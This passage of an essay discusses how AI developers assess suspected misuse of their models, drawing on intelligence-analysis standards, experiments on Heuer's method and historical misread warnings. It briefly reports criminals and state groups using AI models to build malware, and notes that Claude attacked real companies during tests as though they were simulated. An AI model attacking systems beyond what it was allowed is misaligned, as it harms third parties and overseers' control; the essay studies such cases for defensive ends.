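The Iranian group that disclosed its encryption key to Gemini had previously relied on public tools, but in 2025 it used Gemini to help develop its own malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group called this an evolution in the group's capability. Google already knew the group, so it could compare the group's earlier and later work, which is better evidence of uplift than impressive activity on a single account. Hiring better programmers could also explain the change, though disclosing the key suggests that the group's own skill had not improved much.

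Public attack frameworks have changed attackers' behaviour too. Anthropic found several groups using tools such as PentAGI, which automates the steps of an intrusion, or programs derived from them. Someone who downloads one can copy a method that another group spent months developing, so the change in behaviour doesn't mean that attackers have become more skilled.

Better detection is the hardest explanation to assess. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, but that total is as hard to interpret as the ban counts. Companies mostly publish unusual cases, so each report can seem to describe a new phase even if typical misuse has barely changed. Better detection applies less to the six-hour campaign, because Google's Mandiant investigators traced it from the break-in and did not depend on improved monitoring of Gemini accounts. Investigators may, though, have become better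 at recognising AI agents in the files that attackers leave behind.

A developer could separate these explanations better than the published reports do. It could measure the effect of better models by running the same old prompts on an old model and a new one in a closed test environment. It could also apply its current detectors to old accounts and count what it had missed, which would measure the effect of better detection. Any change in what known groups ask for would then be better evidence about the attackers themselves. But the developer would need old records from unflagged accounts as well as banned ones, and it may already have deleted them.

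## Whether the standards of intelligence analysis improve the judgement

Intelligence agencies also have to judge hidden adversaries from partial evidence, and they have written rules for how their analysts should do it. AI developers have adopted some of the agencies' vocabulary, such as "we assess" and "high confidence". The rules behind these phrases are mostly sensible and take little effort to follow, but there is much less evidence that they make analysts more accurate. The best-known technique for comparing explanations can also give badly wrong answers when one explanation is very rare.

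### Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains the American rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the first version in 2007, after Congress demanded better analysis in response to the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate used confidence language without explaining it.

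The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards. Five require analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations, and explain any change from earlier judgements. The other four require relevance to the reader, clear argument, accuracy, and charts or tables where they help.

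Two of the detailed requirements would be especially useful for reviewing accounts. Analysts should state any assumption a conclusion depends on, such as that one person uses the account. They should also name indicators, meaning future observations that would change their judgement.

The directive separates likelihood, which is how probable something is, from analytic confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. A developer that has audited thousands of flagged accounts could have high confidence that a new one has only a 1% chance of being operational. A reviewer with a single ambiguous file might put the chance at 70% but have low confidence in that number.

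Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because some readers will take a sentence like "We have high confidence that the user is likely a criminal" to mean a 60% chance and others a 95% chance.

### Words for probability

In 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1964 he proposed fixed meanings for such words. "Probable", for example, would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points.

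The US and British governments now both use scales of this kind. The UK government says its scale began in Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s. The version below comes from its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
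| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to choose the range above or the range below. British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where possible, what would reduce it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also tell analysts to mark judgements that rest only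 on assumptions.

Neither scale works well for very rare events. In the earlier password stealer example, the detector's flag raised the chance of operational misuse from 0.01% to 0.9%. Both numbers are below the bottom of the US scale, and both count as a "remote chance" on the British one. A reviewer who used only the words would hide a 90-fold difference, so for events this rare it is better to give a number, such as "about 1 in 110".

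Readers also tend to ignore the official meanings. Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the US terms on 924 people online. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the directive only 32% of the time on average. That rose to 66% when the percentages appeared in brackets after the words. Neither a link to the full table nor a pop-up explanation helped substantially. A developer that wants to use these words should therefore print the numbers beside them every time.

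Some analysts find the scale a nuisance. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that a "tiny percentage" of them used the directive's framework, and called it "restrictive and cumbersome". The same article says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the standards, which it defines as less than 30% of the time. The need for that definition illustrates why verbal estimates of probability should come with numbers.

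### Comparing four explanations of the password stealer

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible explanation and then looking for support. He described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles he had written between 1978 and 1986. The current version has eight steps:

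1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
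6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Identify future observations that would change the conclusion.

The table applies this to the password-stealer account. The file of credentials here has thousands of entries from unrelated real organisations.

| Evidence | Student | Authorised tester | Criminal, still preparing | Criminal, already attacking |
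|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a program that collects saved passwords | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Checks whether security products detect it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Keeps working on it for three weeks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorts a file of real credentials from unrelated organisations | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **0** | **0** |

The first three rows fit every hypothesis, so step 4 removes them. They are good evidence that the user isn't an ordinary programmer, but a reviewer choosing between these four hypotheses has already used that fact. Only the file distinguishes between the hypotheses, because an instructor is unlikely to hand out thousands of real passwords and a tester would usually have credentials from one client.

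The matrix is useful because it shows that only one file from three weeks of alarming activity is informative. If that file turned out to be convincing practice data, the main reason for suspecting a criminal would disappear. The matrix also shows that the reviewer has no evidence that distinguishes a criminal who is preparing from one who is already attacking. To tell them apart, the reviewer could check whether the credentials match an old leak, or whether people saved some of the passwords after the program first worked.

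The scoring rule is much worse. Before the reviewer looks at the file, all four hypotheses tie at zero, so the reviewer could take the chance of an ongoing attack to be one in four. The earlier calculation put it at 0.9%, because nearly all flagged accounts are harmless. None of the eight steps involves considering this base rate.

Ignoring the positive ratings can also discard useful evidence. Suppose the reviewer learns that the user paid with a stolen card. Either kind of criminal might do that, so neither gets a negative rating and they still tie. But in the earlier example, a stolen card raised the chance of operational misuse from 31% to 90%.

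Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) give a more extreme case in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*. A hypothesis with four pieces of strong support and one strong inconsistency loses to one with almost no support and one mild inconsistency. Mandel et al. suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but hardly any single fact could refute the claim that a particular user is a criminal.

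A reviewer can keep the matrix and replace the scoring with rough counts. In the earlier example, 45 operational accounts and 100 other accounts had both a flag and such a file. Suppose the 100 were 50 criminals still preparing, 30 testers and 20 students. The chance that the user is some kind of criminal is then 95 out of 145, or about 66%, and the chance that they are already attacking people is 45 out of 145, or about 31%.

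### Two assessments of the same account

A reviewer in a hurry might write this:

> A sophisticated threat actor used our model to develop credential-stealing malware and evade detection. We assess with high confidence that the actor may have compromised multiple organisations.

"Sophisticated" may describe the model's skill more than the user's. "May have" could mean almost any probability, so it is unclear what the reviewer has high confidence in. The reviewer also leaves out that the only link to other organisations is a file the user could have downloaded, and that the user might be a student.

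An assessment that met the directive's standards could look like this:

> This user likely (55–80%) intends to steal other people's passwords, but is unlikely (20–45%) to have attacked anyone yet. The account's records show the user building a program that collects saved passwords, checking whether security products detect it, and sorting a file of about 4,000 real credentials from unrelated organisations. We infer the criminal purpose mainly from the file, but a student practising on a leaked file, or a tester with several clients, could have left the same records. We have low confidence in both judgements because they assume that one person uses the account and depend on rough estimates of how many criminals, students and testers have such a file. We have not compared the credentials with known leaks, and we have no victims' records or client contract. We would judge it very likely (80–95%)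 that attacks are under way if we learned that people saved some of these passwords after the program first worked, and very unlikely (5–20%) if every entry matched an old leak.

The percentages still rest on invented counts, and a real developer would have to estimate its own. But this version separates the user's intent from what they have already done, and it points to an obvious next step, comparing the file with known leaks. It also takes much longer to write, so a developer with thousands of flags a day could only do this for the few cases it investigates closely.

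### Experiments on competing hypotheses

The best experiment so far found no improvement in accuracy from Heuer's method, though his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

In that experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. Half of them, chosen at random, had first taken a half-day course in Heuer's method. All the analysts knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda and a 31% chance that he came from the largest tribe, the Dengo.

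In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), only 9 of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Just 3 of the trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes to reach their conclusions, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. This is the most worrying result for a developer, because operational misuse is far rarer among accounts than any tribe was in the experiment.

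The training did have some benefits. Fifteen trained analysts checked how sensitive their conclusions were to their assumptions, while only one untrained analyst did. Mandel and colleagues found that the trained analysts were also much better at rating how informative the traits were. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group.

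But this didn't improve their final answers. The trained analysts' probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the untrained group and 33 for random guesses. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Both groups also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group.

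A defender of the method could reply that the analysts didn't really use it. Only five of the trained analysts followed the instruction to count only inconsistent evidence, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the method works in practice than in theory, but practice matters more to an organisation deciding whether to train its staff. The nine mismatched conclusions also weaken the argument that a matrix is a reliable record of how an analyst reached a conclusion.

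The task was also unusually tidy, with exact numbers and a captured man who had taken a truth serum. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. This argument is only partly convincing, because the method is partly meant to make analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, and the task gave them all four possible explanations. The analysts were also fairly new, with an average of 14 months in the job, and groups of 25 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

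Other experiments have had mixed results. In a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues with 24 participants, the method reduced the tendency to favour an initial hypothesis among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced analysts. In 2020, Maegherman and colleagues tested it on 191 law students judging a suspect's guilt. It made no difference to how guilty they thought the suspect was, and only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

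Some findings are more favourable. In a January 2000 study, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared the method with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). Coulthart concluded in a 2017 review that the method was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the earlier experiments were small and often lacked proper control groups. They are right that the method isn't proven, but the evidence does support using a matrix to find out which facts matter, as long as reviewers don't use its totals to estimate probabilities.

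### What did improve accuracy

Simple arithmetic improved the British analysts' estimates more than the training did. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people, so a developer could get much of it by having three reviewers estimate the probability separately before they discuss a case. Some of that benefit comes from random errors cancelling out, and averaging random guesses reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved their ranking of the four tribes, which didn't happen with the random guesses.

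Training in probability also seems to help. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) tested a course of less than an hour in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Forecasters who took the course had Brier scores (the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened) 6 to 11% better than those of a control group. The course taught people to look for comparable cases and start from their base rate, which Heuer's eight steps do not.

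In the November 2026 preprint *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, Jackisch, a researcher at the methodology lab of the BND (Germany's foreign intelligence service), proposes that analysts start from the base rate and then move towards their own judgement of the case. They would use their analytic confidence rating to decide how far to move, moving further when confidence was higher.

A developer would need to apply this carefully to rare misuse. Suppose the base rate among flagged accounts is 0.9% and a reviewer thinks the chance for one account is 80%. If the reviewer has low confidence and so moves only a tenth of the way from the base rate to 80%, in percentage points, the estimate still rises to about 9%, almost ten times the base rate. Adjusting the odds with likelihood ratios, as in the earlier calculations, gives a poorly supported hunch less influence.

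Intelligence analysts can be quite accurate when they give numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts were very good at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called 70% likely, for example, tended to happen more often than that. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

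This is encouraging, but Mandel and Barnes had no comparison group, so their study doesn't show that analytic standards made the forecasts accurate. The analysts could also find out whether they had been right, which helps a great deal in learning to judge probabilities. A developer's reviewers often never learn whether a banned user was a criminal.

### How developers word their judgements

AI developers follow these standards unevenly. When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November 2025, it assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The announcement neither defined the phrase nor gave a likelihood, so readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic thought the chance was 80% or 99%. Some of the evidence for the link to China only came out when Jacob Klein spoke to CyberScoop.

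Anthropic's wording about the hotel Wi-Fi hackers is weaker. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links them to Midnight Blizzard. It cites a Russian-speaking operator and the group's methods and targets. But as the matrix shows, evidence can be consistent with several hypotheses. A probability would have been more informative, as would a discussion of whether another Russian group could have left the same traces.

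In its February 2026 report, OpenAI writes that two scam networks "very likely originated in Cambodia". The phrase would mean 80–95% under the US directive, but OpenAI gives no percentage with it. OpenAI explains more clearly why it thinks the users who wrote consulting offers to US officials were in mainland China. They claimed to work for a Hong Kong company but wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland and less common in Hong Kong. They were also active mostly during mainland business hours. Because OpenAI gives this evidence, readers can see that the characters count against the Hong Kong story but the hours do not, since Hong Kong is in the same time zone.

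The developers are better at separating what they know from what they infer. OpenAI uses separate headings for who was behind a scam, how it worked and what impact it had, and warns that its estimates of the impact rely mainly on the scammers' own messages. Anthropic reports that hackers who broke into an energy company "claimed" they could control customers' electric-vehicle chargers, without endorsing the claim. Google also labels experimental and deployed malware separately.

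Some reports also consider alternative explanations. One of the ShinyHunters hackers registered a web address that imitated the French national police, which looks like preparation for phishing. Anthropic considered this but thought the address was more likely branding for the hacker's shop, which sold stolen card details. Google also acknowledged that the North Korean group's questions about defence jobs could have been innocent.

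Developers sometimes revisit earlier judgements. Anthropic, for example, later decided that its claims about what Claude believed during the accidental break-ins had been too strong. Google described a "new operational phase" in November 2025 but went back to describing productivity gains in February 2026, and under the directive, analysts should explain that kind of change.

Predictions in these reports can be hard to check. Anthropic assesses that more attackers "will continue to adopt AI frameworks", but it gives no probability, number or date, so the prediction could hardly be wrong. The directive asks analysts to be clear about likelihood and timing partly so that others can check their accuracy later. Anthropic could have given, for example, an 80% chance that most of the intrusions it investigated in the first half of 2027 would involve such a framework, and then checked that July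 whether they did.

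## What past misread signals show

Developers seldom learn whether they judged a user correctly. Governments have been watching hidden adversaries for much longer, and official inquiries, declassified files and historians' research now show what was happening in some cases that officials misread. Officials sometimes suspected a major attack when something lesser or innocent was going on, and sometimes explained away the signs of a real one.

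### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, intruders were breaking into unclassified computers at US military bases. The Pentagon was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, which had shut weapons inspectors out of several sites, and about 2,000 marines were on their way to the Gulf. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents, investigators traced some of the intrusions to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The targets also seemed consistent with Iraqi involvement, since they included logistics systems the military needed to deploy its forces. Officials asked whether Iraq was behind the attack.

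The intruders turned out to be two 16-year-old boys in California and their mentor, an Israeli teenager.

The traffic's route through Emirnet was weak evidence of who sent it. An Iraqi attack might well have passed through there, but so could an attack by anyone who wanted to hide. The IT Law Wiki lists Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan as other places where investigators saw activity. Without the crisis in the Gulf, the Emirati connection might have looked no more important than the French one. The timing was also weak evidence, because people tried to get into Pentagon computers every day, so any military operation would have coincided with some attempts.

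Officials handled the uncertainty better than the usual account suggests. Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, quotes John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, as saying that after about a week officials thought it was "probably hackers", although the overseas link left some doubt. They were also right to take the break-ins seriously, since the teenagers had compromised more than 500 systems with only moderately sophisticated tools. Hamre may have been right when he called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen, but even in 1998 good organisation was poor evidence that a state was responsible.

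### The Illinois water pump

On November 10, 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that someone using a Russian internet address had hacked a local water district. The intruder had supposedly switched the control system on and off until a pump burned out. The report leaked, and newspapers covered it as a cyberattack on American infrastructure.

ICS-CERT, the federal team that handled security incidents in industrial control systems, sent people to the site to interview staff and collect logs. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report*, published on November 23, 2011, said that the team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen credentials or malicious traffic from Russia.

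The Russian login came from Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system and had logged in remotely while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. The Associated Press (2011) reports that investigators assumed someone had stolen his password. In an interview carried by InfoSec News' *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*, Mimlitz said he could have cleared the matter up with "just one phone call".

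A login from Russia with an Illinois contractor's password was a good reason to call the contractor, but not to report an intrusion without calling first. The investigators also connected the login to a pump breakdown five months later, though pumps break down for many reasons. Anyone who starts from a broken pump and searches months of logs for something odd will probably find it. If one login in 1,000 looks strange, a log of 5,000 logins will contain about five strange ones even if there was no attack. Similarly, a reviewer who reads months of an account's conversations after a single flag will probably find something odd even if the user did nothing wrong.

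### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. NATO held the exercise every year, but that year's had new features. Messages sent beforehand moved forces, on paper, through the stages of alert, and some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. It also came at the end of a series of larger exercises, during which 19,000 American soldiers had flown to Europe under radio silence. The Soviet Union had used exercises as cover for its own invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, so Soviet officers knew that an exercise could hide preparations for an invasion.

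Soviet forces reacted more strongly to the exercise than usual. They flew more than 36 intelligence flights, grounded most other aircraft for about a week, and moved some nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a nuclear attack.

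*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) includes the main official study that supports him. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wrote the study in 1990 after reviewing US intelligence files and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer".

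In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles uses archives from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that Soviet leaders did not fear that Able Archer was cover for a real attack. East German military analysts knew the exercise's script in advance and noted that its nuclear ending was there for training purposes. Soviet officers were listening to the circuits NATO would use to order a nuclear strike, and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. Nobody has found the telegram that Gordievsky remembered. Miles also points out that the Soviet alert ended on November 9, just as the scenario turned nuclear and a disguised attack would have been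 most likely.

Soviet officials may have feared Able Archer more than the available evidence shows. Many Soviet records are still closed, and former officials may not want to admit that they panicked. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then a senior member of the Soviet General Staff, did not remember Able Archer by name but recalled the larger exercises around it as the most dangerous, so searching memoirs for the name could miss some of the fear. The National Security Archive (2025) also cites American intercepts indicating that the Soviet 4th Air Army had prepared for "immediate use of nuclear weapons". A confidential Soviet military article from February 1984 described NATO's exercises as hard to distinguish from preparations for a large-scale attack.

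Together, this is fairly strong evidence that the Politburo did not expect an attack, but much weaker evidence about what commanders in the field expected. Some of them may have been frightened even though their leaders were not.

Any such fear would have rested on signs common to nuclear exercises and nuclear attacks. Soviet intelligence was collecting such signs through Project RYaN, an attempt to detect a surprise attack, but some had ordinary causes. According to the journalist Ben Macintyre, US bases had tightened security after the bombing of a marine barracks in Beirut, and the extra coded traffic between London and Washington was about the American invasion of Grenada. KGB stations abroad also had to report alarming information even when their officers doubted it. An increase in reports was therefore poor evidence that the danger was growing.

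American analysts may have made the opposite mistake. In 1984, they concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The advisory board called this overconfident and complained that the analysts had assumed the Kremlin knew the United States would not attack first. If Miles is right, the analysts were correct about the leaders but may still have been more confident than their evidence allowed.

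### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong. The New York Times reports that the agencies had until then agreed that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear weapons programme. The alloy was strong enough for the rotors of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and the CIA concluded that the tubes were meant for that use. *Iraq’s Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the agencies' joint estimate of October 2002, judged that Iraq had restarted its programme. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a later presidential commission's report, the estimate also judged that Iraq could have a nuclear device by the end of the decade.

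The CIA's case was stronger than it looks now. According to a book excerpt in National Review, Iraq ordered the tubes secretly and to unusually tight tolerances. After the authorities seized them in the Middle East, an Iraqi agent claimed they were for race-car parts in Lebanon. But UN sanctions prohibited Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose, so Iraq would have had to lie even if they were for rockets. The cover story was good evidence that Iraq was breaking sanctions, but it hardly helped to show whether the tubes were for centrifuges or rockets.

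The tubes were for rockets, and Iraq had used tubes of the same alloy and size in artillery rockets for years. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes poorly suited to enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, calling artillery rockets "far more likely" in a dissent quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*. In 2004, a Senate committee concluded that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets, as the Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence* reports. The presidential commission blamed a failure to do proper technical analysis, in a finding reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005).

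All the agencies agreed that Iraq could have modified the tubes to make centrifuge rotors. The mistake was to infer from this that Iraq meant to do so, and then to treat the purchase as the main evidence of a whole programme. This mistake was easier to make because Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Western agencies had underestimated that programme, so analysts now expected a second hidden one. When they found little direct evidence of it, they could attribute that to Iraq's skill at concealment.

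### Pearl Harbor

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages. In September, the Japanese government told its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships were in each. In early December, Japanese diplomats began burning their codes. The Japanese navy changed its radio call signs for the second time in about a month, and American naval intelligence lost track of its aircraft carriers. On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft approaching. An officer told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers from California. The attack killed about 2,400 Americans.

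The United States did expect war. A warning to its commanders on November 27 named the Philippines, Borneo and the coast near Thailand as likely targets, and Japan did attack in Southeast Asia. But expecting an attack there was no reason to rule out one elsewhere. When the carriers went silent, naval intelligence assumed they were in home waters, where they had apparently stayed during earlier Japanese advances that year. The army's commander in Hawaii was mainly worried about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together for easier guarding, which also made them easier to bomb.

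Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian of intelligence, explained the failure in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She used "signal" for a clue to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading material around it. In her view, the Americans had plenty of signals but could not pick them out of the noise. Tokyo was also asking about ships in Panama, Manila and other ports, so its questions about Honolulu stood out less then than they do now. The request to divide the harbour into areas was more unusual, but some officers thought it was just a way to shorten messages.

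Japan's questions about ships had a low likelihood ratio because it asked them about many ports. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. By then, readers know which few of the thousands of messages to look at.

### The Yom Kippur attack

In the autumn of 1973, Israel could see Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering near its lines. Egypt described its movements as an exercise, and it had held many before. In May, Israel had partly mobilised its army in response to similar signs, but no attack had come. This time, Israeli military intelligence judged war improbable until the day before it began. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, and the war killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers.

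Israeli intelligence relied on a theory, known as "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could neutralise Israel's air force, particularly long-range bombers, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The theory came from good sources and had once been right. But in late 1972, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt decided to fight a limited war without the bombers, using anti-aircraft missiles to protect his troops as they crossed the Suez Canal. Israel continued to treat Egypt's lack of bombers as evidence that it would not attack.

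The analysts could learn little from the troop movements, because an exercise and an invasion both require troops, bridging equipment and heavy radio traffic. The Soviet Union's sudden evacuation of its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria, shortly before the attack, was much better evidence, because a routine exercise would not have been a reason to evacuate them. Some Israeli analysts suggested that the Soviets had quarrelled with their Arab allies, which was possible but much less likely than an attack. A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, had argued days earlier that the exercise was cover for a real attack, but his superiors did not pass on his assessment. After the war, Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed intelligence officers for clinging to the concept.

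### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included several trained scientists. From 1990, it repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but none of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings in Tokyo, where members were spraying anthrax from the roof. Officials took a sample, but scientists didn't test it until years later, when they identified a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

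The cult had much more success with sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994, it released the gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. Police first suspected a local man who had reported the emergency and kept chemicals at home, though his own wife was among the victims. Later that year, police found traces linked to sarin near one of the cult's compounds, but they had not yet raided it when members released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

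The authorities mostly didn't know about Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks, although people often tell the story as a warning against dismissing failed attempts. The clearer mistake was suspecting the man in Matsumoto because of where he lived and what he owned. The failures are still instructive for anyone who does see such attempts. A 2011 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members, found that the cult's chemical programme was much more capable than its biological one. Someone who had watched only the biological programme might have correctly judged it ineffective and then wrongly decided that the cult was harmless.

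### Reading accounts with these mistakes in mind

Investigators of AI accounts can make almost the same mistake of treating a location as an identity. An account's network address may belong to a proxy, a reseller relay or a customer on holiday. Sometimes the developer can ask the account holder, which the Illinois investigators didn't do. If a company's API key suddenly appears in another country and starts scanning networks, the developer can phone the company's security team and ask whether the work is theirs. It should not just write to the contact address on the account, because a thief may be reading the messages. Asking is less useful when the account holder is the suspect, because a criminal will also have an innocent explanation to offer.

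A fixed theory of the adversary may be even more dangerous for developers than it was for Israel, because the facts change faster. A reviewer who still thinks that only skilled teams can break into well-defended networks may dismiss a clumsy user with capable agents, much as Israeli analysts dismissed an army without bombers. A theory that a user is guilty can last just as long, because a reviewer can attribute missing evidence to good concealment, as analysts could with Iraq.

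The military problem of telling exercises from attacks partly applies to AI accounts. Criminals pose as students or testers, and Claude attacked real companies during tests as though they were part of the simulation. As in 1973, seeing more of the same alarming activity won't settle whether it is an exercise or an attack. A reviewer needs evidence that wouldn't belong in an exercise, such as a ransom note to a real company. But an army on exercise is already in position to attack, whereas a student who has broken into a practice machine may be no closer to a real victim. Warsaw Pact analysts also knew Able Archer's script in advance, while few developers know what a customer's security test will involve.

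A user's failure is weak evidence that they are harmless if they have money, helpers and other methods to try. A developer may see only the method that failed, as someone watching only Aum's biological weapons work would have. Still, most people who fail to get a program working never attack anyone. Aum was dangerous partly because it had already committed murder and kept trying for years with different weapons. That kind of persistence deserves more attention than any single failure.

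The biggest difference is that few AI accounts belong to adversaries. American officials in 1941 knew that Japan was hostile and had to work out where and when it would attack. Israel likewise knew who its enemies were. A developer usually has to find out whether an account belongs to an adversary, so a threshold that makes sense for a hostile army on the border would flag huge numbers of harmless users. Restricting an account also rarely carries a risk like that of mobilising an army, which can provoke the war it is meant to prevent. That was the danger of an American alert in response to the Soviet one in 1983.

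### Jervis on misperception and Betts on unavoidable failure

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information into what they already believe. This is often reasonable, because nobody could interpret ambiguous evidence without some prior theory, and someone who abandoned a good theory at every odd report would make more mistakes. But people can fit almost anything into their theory without noticing how little the evidence supports it. Jervis also found that people tend to see other governments' actions as more centralised and more carefully planned than they are, a tendency that could easily lead an official to mistake the work of three teenagers for that of a government.

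Jervis doubted that the people who got these cases right were more open-minded than those who got them wrong. People whose warnings came true were often just as attached to their theories, which happened to fit. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects every security researcher will eventually catch a criminal, but that success would be poor evidence of good judgement.

Jervis later concluded that better analysis of Iraq would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. That seems right about the estimate as a whole, because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before and was obstructing inspectors. It is less convincing about the tubes, which the Energy Department's experts had assessed correctly before the war.

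Richard Betts, another American political scientist, went further in his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, arguing that some intelligence failures are inevitable. The evidence is often ambiguous however well an agency is organised, and each remedy causes new problems. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms, and their readers learn to ignore the warnings. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues may come to treat the objections as a formality, or the objector may give a bad theory more weight than it deserves. Betts also thought the worst mistakes came more often from the leaders who received the analysis than from the analysts.

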